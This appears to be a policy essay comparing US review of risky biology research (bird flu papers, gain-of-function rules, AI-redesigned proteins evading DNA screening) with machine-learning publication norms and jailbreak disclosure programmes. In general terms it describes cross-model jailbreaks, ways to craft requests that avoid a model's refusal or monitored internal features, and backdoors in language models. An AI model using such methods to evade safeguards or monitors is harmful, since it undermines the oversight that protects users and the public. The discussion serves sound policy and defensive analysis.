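In the United States, officials review risky biology research mainly by attaching conditions to public funding. A funding agency can ask for changes to an experiment before it begins or refuse to fund it. Officials came to prefer this approach after a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over two bird flu papers, when the experiments were already finished and the only decision left was how much to publish. The closest parallel to a weakness shared by several AI models came in 2025, when researchers reported that AI software could redesign dangerous proteins so that several DNA-screening tools missed them. The researchers handled the finding much as security researchers handle a software flaw.

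### The Fink report

The US National Research Council proposed a general scheme for reviewing research that could be misused in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). Biologists call it the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The committee had in mind the anthrax letters of 2001 and the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the start of private efforts to prevent the misuse of made-to-order DNA to the poliovirus work.

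Fink's committee listed seven kinds of experiment that called for review, such as making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it escape detection. University biosafety committees would look at proposals first. The committee wanted scientists and journals to decide for themselves what to publish, with advice from a new national board. Journal editors had already accepted, in a joint statement in 2003, that they might sometimes have to change or reject a paper because of the harm it could do. The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could make recommendations but not enforce them.

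### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*. Each group had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died.

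In December 2011, NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had never asked for this before. The following month, leading flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year.

Supporters of redaction argued that a virus this lethal could cause a catastrophic pandemic if it spread easily between people, and that a published method would help anyone with a suitable laboratory make it. They thought officials could preserve most of the research's benefit by sharing the details privately with scientists who needed them. Supporters of full publication replied that people monitoring flu around the world needed to know which genetic changes to look for, and that a secret shared with so many people would soon leak. Countries that supplied virus samples also expected to see the results.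 Critics of full publication doubted that monitoring was thorough or fast enough for anyone to act on the information.

The plan for private sharing failed because US officials could not find a practical and lawful way to give the details to some scientists and withhold them from others. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. NSABB met again in March to consider revised versions, which made clearer that Fouchier's altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also heard new evidence that the details could help with monitoring. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

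The board therefore changed its advice partly because of new information about the virus and partly because there was no system for controlled access. Even with such a system, redaction would not have reduced the risk of an accident, since both laboratories already had the virus. This is a major reason to review experiments before they start. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments.

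### Four policies in fourteen years

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research in March 2012, while NSABB was reconsidering the papers. Officials later widened the scope of review, then replaced the whole system.

| Policy | Research that triggers review | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, extended in 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins | The funding agency, and later also the researcher's institution |
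| 2017 | Work expected to enhance a pathogen that is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | A panel in the funder's department, before it awards the money |
| 2024 | Many more agents and kinds of experiment, and any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and the funding agency, with a departmental review for the most dangerous work |
| 2026 | Seven outcomes, for any biological agent | The institution, then one national board |

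Under the 2012 policy, an agency could ask researchers to change an experiment or to voluntarily remove details from a paper. It could also classify the work or withdraw its funding. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for about 20 projects on flu and two coronaviruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted the review that the 2017 policy called for.

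By early 2023, the department's panel had considered only three projects under that review, and at least two of them went ahead. Both laboratories from the 2012 dispute received approval for further flu work. The low count could mean that few scientists wanted to do such experiments, or that some changed their plans to avoid a review, which the count would not reveal. NSABB (2023) offered a different explanation, finding that the definitions were too narrow because they overemphasized pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Covid shows the problem with requiring both. As Zimmer and Mueller pointed out, its fatality rate is low compared with that of Ebola or smallpox, but it is so contagious that it caused devastation worldwide.

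The 2024 policy responded to this criticism. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it deserved an A minus and was much clearer than the old guidance, but that the public would learn too little about the risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and would place substantial new burdens on institutions.

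Institutions had to comply with the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order calling for the policy to be replaced, and NIH withdrew its instructions for it on 7 May. The order also told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order defined this as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making it more harmful or transmissible.

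The suspensions affected far more projects than the 2017 review had. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. It also reported that a senior NIH official had flagged another 172 awards, on various subjects, for possible suspension.

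Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. In a letter about the order, the American Society for Microbiology complained that NIH had stopped tuberculosis experiments that researchers had carried out safely for more than 40 years. These cases show that a broad rule can interrupt a great deal of work, but nobody has published an assessment of what the paused projects might have led to, so it is unclear how much danger the rule removed.

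### The rules at the end of 2026

The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas earlier policies had subjected similar work to extra review. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

- It aims to produce one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so. Examples are making an agent more harmful, making it easier to spread, weakening the protection that a vaccine gives, and recreating an extinct pathogen.
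- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or serious losses in agriculture. The definition explicitly allows for an information hazard, so a project could qualify because of what others might learn from it.

The policy has no list of organisms. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, and to any component of one that can do so. A separate category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that experts would expect to produce one of the seven outcomes with a non-trivial likelihood. Agencies can fund this work, but only after a review:

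1. The lead researcher checks the proposal against the definitions and states the result in writing.
2. If the work may qualify, the researcher and a panel at the institution, with at least five qualified members, complete a first analysis of risks and benefits. They do this before applying for the money.
3. If the agency is interested, the researcher and the panel write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
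4. A single national board studies both documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Its members must include specialists in microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project, and on what terms.
6. The institution's panel checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.

The terms can include changes to the experiment, tighter computer security and limits on who may enter the laboratory or handle materials. Researchers may also have to alert a journal's publisher before they submit a manuscript. If a project might be crossing into the prohibited category, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The national board can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work raises no such concern. A researcher or institution that breaks the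 rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy imposes no duties on journals, though it suggests that editors consider a stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. Control over publication therefore comes mostly from the funding terms that researchers accept years before they write a paper.

Most of this was not yet operating by late November 2026. Agencies were supposed to create the national board within 90 days and issue detailed guidance within 120, by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days. NIH announced in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would remain paused until its own requirements were ready. In its list of regulatory changes, which has entries up to mid-November, Harvard Medical School still described those projects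 as paused and advised researchers to watch for the guidance. At the end of 2026, the ban is in force, but researchers whose projects were paused in 2025 are still waiting for the review that could release them.

### Lists or judgement

A list of regulated organisms is easy to follow because a researcher can look up an organism to see whether the rules apply, and an official can check the answer. But a list covers only the dangers its compilers anticipated, and researchers can now alter organisms or design biological parts that resemble nothing on it. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* makes the same objection to DNA-screening tools that search for sequences from known pathogens, because some harmful constructs might not use a pathogen's sequence.

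Removing the list leaves more room for judgement, and scientists who criticise the 2026 policy mostly object to how uncertain that judgement is. Lipsitch, despite having long called for stricter control, thought that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the same reporters that the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

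The penalties probably make the uncertainty worse. A researcher who wrongly declares a project harmless could lose five years of funding, which is far worse than giving up one borderline experiment. Cautious researchers may therefore drop work that the board would have approved, and nobody can count those projects either.

### A weakness shared by DNA-screening tools

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The company's software compares the sequence a customer requests with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If there is a close match, staff can look into the order before shipping it. This check matters because DNA carries the instructions for proteins, some of which are dangerous.

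In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this check. Such tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape. Most screening software looked for resemblance to known sequences, so a rewritten protein might get past much of it. The companies had built their software separately, but it shared this weakness because it relied on the same method.

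In a computer-based test, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source software to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran the sequences through four screening tools. None of the tools caught the variants reliably. Horvitz told the public radio station WBHM, in *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, that the rewritten sequences got past screening systems used worldwide.

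The researchers treated this as a security flaw. They worked confidentially with DNA companies and the makers of the screening software, who developed and installed patches before the paper came out. Several people responsible for the affected tools became co-authors. According to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a review of such tests, the patched tools flagged 97% of the AI-designed variants. Wittmann and colleagues report this improvement for the variants more likely to have kept their original function, so about 3% of the most worrying group still escaped. Software predicted which variants these were. The researchers did not make any of the dangerous proteins, and many of the variants may not work.

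The process took nearly two years. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023, and *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025. Part of the delay came because the work was difficult to describe. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

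Horvitz recalls in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that some colleagues the team consulted wanted full openness so that others could check the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on tiered access. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and methods and decides how much each applicant may see. An endowment from the team pays for this. *Science* had never before published a paper on such terms.

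US officials had tried and failed to set up roughly this arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2012. It worked this time partly because a private organisation ran it, and partly because there was less to keep secret. The design software was already free to download, so a skilled person who read the paper could try to repeat the experiment without the withheld data. Controlled access limited what Bostrom calls the data hazard, but publishing the paper still released the idea.

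### What the patched tools still miss

Someone who wanted a dangerous sequence might also order it in pieces and join them later. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether the patched tools would recognise the pieces. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins of concern, nearly all of them redesigned by AI, into about 700,000 fragments of eight different lengths. They did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms. Their score, the Matthews correlation coefficient, combines both kinds of error:

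MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of dangerous sequences that a tool flagged, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of harmless sequences that it passed, and FP is the number it flagged by mistake. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that flags sequences at random scores about 0. If a tool checks 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences and gets 90 of each right, its score is (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.8. If it gets only 75 of each right, the score falls to 0.5.

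Two of the four tools did about as well on fragments of 50 nucleotides (DNA letters) as on whole sequences, though US guidance from 2024 initially required only 200. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of both did better, but even with these included, scores at 50 nucleotides ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a DNA company's protection depends considerably on which tool it uses.

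These results are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already detected at full length. The test measured how well the tools recognise pieces of proteins they can already detect, and left out most of the variants the tools had missed.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues are more reassured by a separate laboratory study that used harmless proteins. Its results suggest that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software while keeping the protein functional. But design tools are improving, and the patched software would miss working proteins that barely resemble known ones. The researchers want tools that predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for use. They placed the laboratory data under the control of IBBIS too.

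A patch also protects only the companies that install it. From 13 July 2027, a new US policy on DNA screening will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that meet its standards, according to Harvard Medical School's list. Customers without federal funding will still be able to buy from other suppliers. The Institute for Progress estimates in *How to secure the DNA supply chain* that fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security.

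### How far the comparison with AI holds

The DNA study resembles finding a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Independent products failed in the same way because they used the same approach, and the researchers told the products' owners before telling the public. The owners' patches, like a new filter against jailbreaks, did not remove the underlying cause, which is that proteins with different sequences can have the same function.

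Cooperation was probably easier in biology, though. The researchers had to reach only a few software makers and DNA companies, many of which already worked together on security through an industry consortium. AI developers are more numerous, differ widely in how much they invest in safeguards, and cannot patch copies of open-weight models they have already released.

Attackers can also test their work far more easily in AI than in biology. Someone who redesigns a toxin on a computer does not know whether it works until they obtain the DNA, make the protein and test it, which takes skill, equipment and time. An attacker who tries a jailbreak sees the model's answer within seconds, and FAR.AI's tests showed that searching for one can cost little on weakly defended models. Withholding the details of an attack therefore probably delays attackers less in AI than it does in biology.

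Biology's system of review depends on institutions that have no close equivalent in AI. Dangerous pathogens require specialised laboratories, and universities that run them already have safety committees. Many of those universities need federal grants, so the threat of losing five years of funding gives them a strong reason to comply. A jailbreak researcher may need only a computer and an account with an AI company. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a condition on public grants would not cover most of it. Privately funded research is a gap in biology too, and according to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work would take new legislation.

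Biology's rules are also much looser for work done entirely on computers. The 2026 policy does not prohibit computational research, even if it involves designing new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern takes part. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but researchers do not need its permission. If AI research followed the same rule, most work on shared properties and jailbreaks would need no review.

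The physical controls in biology can limit the damage from some jailbreaks. A person who persuades a chatbot to help with a biological weapon must still obtain materials, and may have to order DNA from a company that screens its customers. This is one reason for AI companies to care about DNA screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws to make such screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) published the letter with *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. A person who uses a jailbroken model to write malicious software doesn't need to order any materials, so no supplier can stop them by refusing an order.

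## How has machine-learning research reviewed its own risks?

Machine-learning researchers mostly decide for themselves whether their work is safe to publish. The main conferences ask authors about possible harm and can send a paper to ethics reviewers for advice. But they do this after the research is finished, when the paper may already be online. Conference organisers can reject a paper on ethical grounds, though they rarely do.

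### GPT-2 and staged release

In the best-known early attempt to withhold research, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August while watching for misuse, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

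Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 and making its claims hard to check. In August 2019, two computer science graduates from Brown University released their own model of the same size, so OpenAI's delay kept this kind of model from the public for about six months. It is unclear whether the delay was useful. No misuse was observed, but that may be because people had time to prepare or because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone do much harm.

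Staged release also suits models better than findings. OpenAI could release a small version of its model first because it had several sizes and controlled the only copies. Researchers who discover how refusal works inside many models cannot release a smaller version of that finding first.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations for releasing AI research responsibly. There were two for each of three groups:

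- **Researchers** should disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work.
- **Research leaders** should consider those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identify harmful ones.
- **Conferences and journals** should make consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for judging risk.

The Partnership also described several alternatives to immediate publication. Researchers can wait until protections are in place, until a date fixed in advance, or until a certain event occurs, such as another group being about to publish similar work. They can also limit access to people who request it and have a good reason. The Partnership thought these measures could reduce the number of people able to misuse the work and give others time to prepare, but it did not expect them to prevent misuse permanently. For most research,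 it still favoured publishing as openly as possible.

One group's caution achieves little if others do not cooperate. In one of the Partnership's examples, a company delays a release to work on protections, while a competitor uses the time to launch a similar system without any. In another, a team withholds its training data for safety reasons, and a conference rejects the paper because its rules require all data to be public. The Partnership also warned that a company might claim to be acting responsibly when it was really protecting its intellectual property.

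### From impact statements to checklists

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, had already begun to act on some of these ideas. In 2020, it required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, good and bad, and introduced a separate ethics review.

A year later, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. It said it wanted to cover more aspects of responsible research and fit the questions better into the process of writing a paper (NeurIPS, 2021). Possible harm became one of several subjects, alongside others such as reproducibility.

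The checklist is still compulsory. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its handbook that they don't need a section on broader impacts but should still consider possible harms, which they can discuss anywhere in the paper. NeurIPS (2022) had earlier suggested ways to reduce harm, including restricting access to a model and publishing a defence along with an attack.

According to the checklist's instructions, NeurIPS will reject, without review, any paper that omits the checklist. But the 2026 handbook tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. This removes a reason to hide risks, but it also means that a superficial answer probably does little to hurt a paper's chances of acceptance.

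Conferences on language technology use a similar form. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for several of them, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, it has published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, as announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can therefore compare authors' answers about risk with what they published, but cannot tell from the checklist whether answering the questions led the authors to change anything.

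### What ethics reviewers can do

At NeurIPS, ethics review is a second stage that most often begins when somebody involved in the main review raises a concern:

1. A reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the reviewers, flags a possible breach of the conference's Code of Ethics.
2. An ethics reviewer judges whether the concern is valid and whether the authors have done enough about it. NeurIPS tells ethics reviewers that they may conclude there is no problem, and expects them to do so for some papers.
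3. The authors read the comments and can reply.
4. The main reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account in deciding whether to accept the paper.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject one on ethical grounds however good its science is. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) described such rejections as rare and said that in past cases it had given authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The main ethics review period in 2026 lasted two weeks in July, and each reviewer had up to five papers.

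Under the Code of Ethics, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures and provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. These duties are hard to reconcile when a paper describes a weakness shared across models. If a jailbreak works on ten companies' models, the authors may face ten disclosure procedures, and a full account of the experiment could contain most of what an attacker needs. Researchers who tested DNA-screening tools faced a similar conflict between reproducibility and preventing misuse when *Science* rejected their first, deliberately vague description.

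Other conferences ask for similar things. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, lists inappropriate applications, such as weapons, as a category of ethical concern. Papers in this category should discuss the risks thoughtfully and may suggest ways to reduce them where appropriate. Discussing the risks can make a paper more candid, but it doesn't make the paper's method harder to misuse.

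The process also depends on reviewers noticing a risk, which is easier in a paper about jailbreaks than in one about a general tool. In *DUNE*, for example, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split units of a neural network that respond to several unrelated concepts into parts that each respond mainly to one. They tested the method mostly on image models and showed that it can steer a model's behaviour one concept at a time. A reviewer would have little reason to flag such work, even though the method might one day help someone weaken a model's safeguards as well as study them.

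Outsiders cannot easily judge how much ethics review achieves. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers it flags, and only an accepted paper's authors can decide to publish its ethics review. This protects authors from suspicion over concerns that prove groundless, but it also prevents outsiders from counting how many papers the process changed or finding out whether reviewers missed the riskiest ones.

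### Papers that are already public

NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online before or during review, so an attack may be public before an ethics reviewer sees it. Most machine-learning researchers use arXiv, a free server for papers that may not have been peer reviewed. Its moderators check matters such as subject, originality and format before a paper appears. arXiv's listed reasons for refusing a paper do not include the risk of misuse, but the list is not exhaustive and the moderators have wide discretion.

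In 2026, arXiv announced stricter enforcement against authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist. They risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). A carefully written paper about a dangerous jailbreak would not break that rule. Preprint servers in biology have a similar gap. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes their oversight of dual-use research as looser than at journals, or absent.

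Posting a paper is also hard to undo. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it becomes part of the permanent record, and authors who change their minds about the risk normally cannot have it removed. The most important decision therefore comes before posting, when usually only the authors and their colleagues have seen the work.

### Whether to publish research on model internals

Researchers who study the inner workings of models have debated for several years whether to publish their findings. At first, they worried mainly about advancing AI capabilities rather than enabling attacks. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether work that explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal components might make AI more capable faster than it made it safer. Researchers who understand how a model works may also see how to build a more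 powerful one.

Some safety researchers feared that H3, a new design for language models, was an advance in capabilities that had come out of interpretability research. Chan recalled in a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study* that this concern was one reason for the 2023 post, but did not think H3 should change anyone's view much in either direction.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had so far contributed very little to making models more capable, because most advances had come from broad insights and trial and error. They did not find this very reassuring, since the research might have been too immature to be useful for anything, in which case its benefits and risks would grow together. The evidence on past gains also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts informal studies of attention,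 the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of a text, as interpretability and credits them with numerous fundamental improvements to models.

The discussion led to a proposal for differential publishing. Researchers would at first share work that could greatly increase capabilities only with a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few decisions to account for most of the effect, so someone who had published five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one would be equally safe.

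The people they consulted disagreed, as did readers who replied:

- Several favoured publishing almost everything. One reader argued that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publication gives the smaller field a larger relative boost. Another thought that interpretability would improve as ordinary software does, through thousands of users finding faults and making small changes, which secrecy would prevent.
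- Nate Soares would ideally have built a large research community that shared its findings internally and kept them from everyone else. A reader, James Payor, also favoured keeping work within trusted groups, because a paper that attracts people to safety research can equally inspire those designing more powerful models.
- Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper put more weight on the choice of project. If a result would be too dangerous to publish, they thought, researchers should often work on something else. Nanda added that newcomers worried about this far too much, since a first project was unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

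Differential publishing requires researchers to predict how others will use a result, which Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged is often hard. For example, Arditi and colleagues judged that publishing the refusal direction added little risk. That may have been reasonable for the method as they described it, but it didn't account for the free tool that later made the method much easier to use.

By 2026, attacks had become more prominent in the discussion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls interpretability methods "inherently dual-use". Attackers with access to a model could use a published account of how it refuses dangerous requests to write requests that do not trigger the refusal. If developers reveal which internal features they monitor, attackers can look for inputs that leave those features inactive. Methods for correcting a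 model's factual knowledge can also insert false information.

Barez and colleagues nevertheless reject blanket restrictions on interpretability research. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets independent researchers repeat the work and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. But they want researchers to consider the harm that a detailed analysis of a safety mechanism could do, and sometimes to withhold it. They also say that researchers who find a flaw in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before releasing the details.

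These positions are compatible, because withholding one analysis is much less drastic than restricting a field. But the argument from history is weaker than the argument for independent checking. A discovery that helps both sides may still help one more than the other, and the uncensored models suggest that which side gains more can depend on whether anyone can update the affected systems. Barez and colleagues also recommend testing a system against attackers who know its safeguards completely. A developer whose safeguards passed this test would have much less to fear from publication.

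### What authors withhold, and why

Researchers often explain their decision about what to release in a few paragraphs near the end of a paper. Mahmoud and colleagues, who found internal features common to different backdoors, give a fairly full explanation in their ethics statement. They withheld the backdoored models and the data behind them, and state that they never deployed the models. They published the rest mainly because the attack methods were already public.

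According to the statement, others can also repeat the work using the published attack methods it cites and the training details in the appendix. Withholding the models therefore keeps ready-made backdoored models out of circulation, but a skilled attacker can still learn how to make them. The paper also identifies the shared features by their numbers in a dictionary that anyone can download, so attackers could try to design backdoors that avoid them. Defenders need this information to use the result, so withholding it would have removed much of the paper's value.

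Ball and colleagues justified their work by the long-term value of understanding jailbreaks. The paper on Boundary Point Jailbreaking left out details because companies were still using the safeguards involved.

Some of these grounds are easier to check than others. A reader can look up whether an attack method was already public, although a new paper may still draw attackers' attention to it. Nobody can check a prediction about long-term benefits when the paper appears. Authors also have a career interest in publishing, and few are trained to assess risk. The Partnership on AI raised both concerns and asked whether researchers should be responsible for this assessment at all.

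### Whether more jailbreak papers are worth writing

The case for publishing an attack is weaker if defenders learn very little from the paper. In *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Javier Rando argues that this is true of most new jailbreak papers. Rando compares them to entries in the ImageNet competition, in which research groups tried to beat each other's scores at recognising pictures. Many papers add a new fictional scenario to a known kind of attack, such as asking a model to play a role, and report a success rate a few points higher.

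Rando judges a project by whether it will reveal a new kind of vulnerability or only exploit a known one more effectively. In support, Rando points out that researchers still measure models' robustness with the original automated search by Zou and colleagues rather than its slightly better successors. Rando also sees little to learn from showing that a small change to an attack defeats a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando would prefer work that breaks defences whose developers claim they are robust, or that examines new kinds of system, such as agents.

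Colleagues raised several objections, which Rando added to the post. One was that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so a test they apply to themselves may exclude very little. Another was that small contributions bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed with this, but thought the same people could usually achieve more on less familiar problems. Others suggested that systems were becoming more robust. Rando accepted this, but attributed most of the progress to the complexity and secrecy of commercial products, and noted that people had still broken every system in some way.

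A stronger reply is that published attacks now help companies defend their products. Sangfor's staff search recent papers for new attacks to retrain their filter on, and FAR.AI built its leaderboard mostly from published techniques. A paper that adds one more variation may teach scientists nothing new about why models fail, but still give defenders a useful test or training example. However, this mainly helps companies that update their safeguards, and attackers can use the same variation against companies that do not.

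Rando's test would also change which risks researchers take. A slightly better role-play prompt adds little for attackers who already have hundreds. A new kind of vulnerability that affects many models is much more valuable to both science and attackers. If conferences accepted only papers on new kinds of vulnerability, they would publish fewer attacks, but those attacks would need more careful review than conferences now provide.

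### Who can change a paper

A paper's authors have the most power over it but are the least independent judges of its risks. Independent reviewers usually get involved later and can do less.

| Who reviews | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The authors | At any time before release | Change or withhold anything |
| The authors' employer, if it has a review process | Usually before release | Delay or prevent publication |
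| arXiv's moderators | Before the paper appears online | Refuse it, mainly for reasons of scope and quality |
| NeurIPS ethics reviewers | After submission, usually if someone flags the paper | Advise the authors and the main reviewers |
| NeurIPS program chairs | Before or after acceptance | Reject the paper, or revoke its place at the conference |

Penalties from program chairs can damage a career, which may make authors more careful, but they cannot stop a finding from spreading if the paper is already online. Agencies that fund biology research, by contrast, can require changes to an experiment before it produces results.

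Employers could review research earlier. The Partnership on AI thought that internal review could reduce harm and increase public trust, but warned that researchers might avoid a slow process. It suggested quickly identifying low-risk work so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. Small organisations might still struggle to afford this, and a company's reviewers may be tempted to suppress findings for commercial reasons.

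The Partnership also proposed a pool of outside experts whom researchers could consult before publishing. Security specialists, social scientists and representatives of affected communities would advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements. Researchers would get independent judgement while they could still change a paper, and no one would have a veto. The organisers would have to choose the experts carefully when a weakness was shared by several companies' models, because many of the people best able to judge it work for those companies or their competitors.

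## How are jailbreaks that affect several developers reported now?

A person who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, under different rules. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks but usually require the finder to keep them secret. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their reward programmes. Some leading developers also privately tell each other about weaknesses, but outsiders cannot submit reports this way. In June 2026, a report about one company's model reached the US government, which restricted the model about a day later.

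### What each company accepts

Companies often invite outsiders to report flaws through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Some make participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compared the companies' reporting channels in August 2026. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the non-profit AI safety research organisation MATS Research, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, both have experience of reporting jailbreaks. They wrote the essay to argue for reform, but the companies' own terms support most of their description of the channels.

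| Channel | Jailbreaks it covers | Secrecy | Who judges severity | May the finder tell another company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | NDA, even after a fix | Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 | No NDA, but the finder coordinates publication with Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
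| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass OpenAI's biology test | NDA on all findings | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Google's in-product feedback | Harmful answers, but not the method behind them | No NDA | Google | No NDA prevents it |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Any | No NDA | SpaceXAI | No NDA prevents it |
| Meta | None | – | – | – |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000, based on an internal rubric, for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Applicants need Anthropic's approval to join. After signing an NDA, participants may say publicly that they are in the program, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one it has already fixed. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions for safety research and related purposes. It could therefore pass a jailbreak to OpenAI,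 while the person who found it would need Anthropic's consent to do so.

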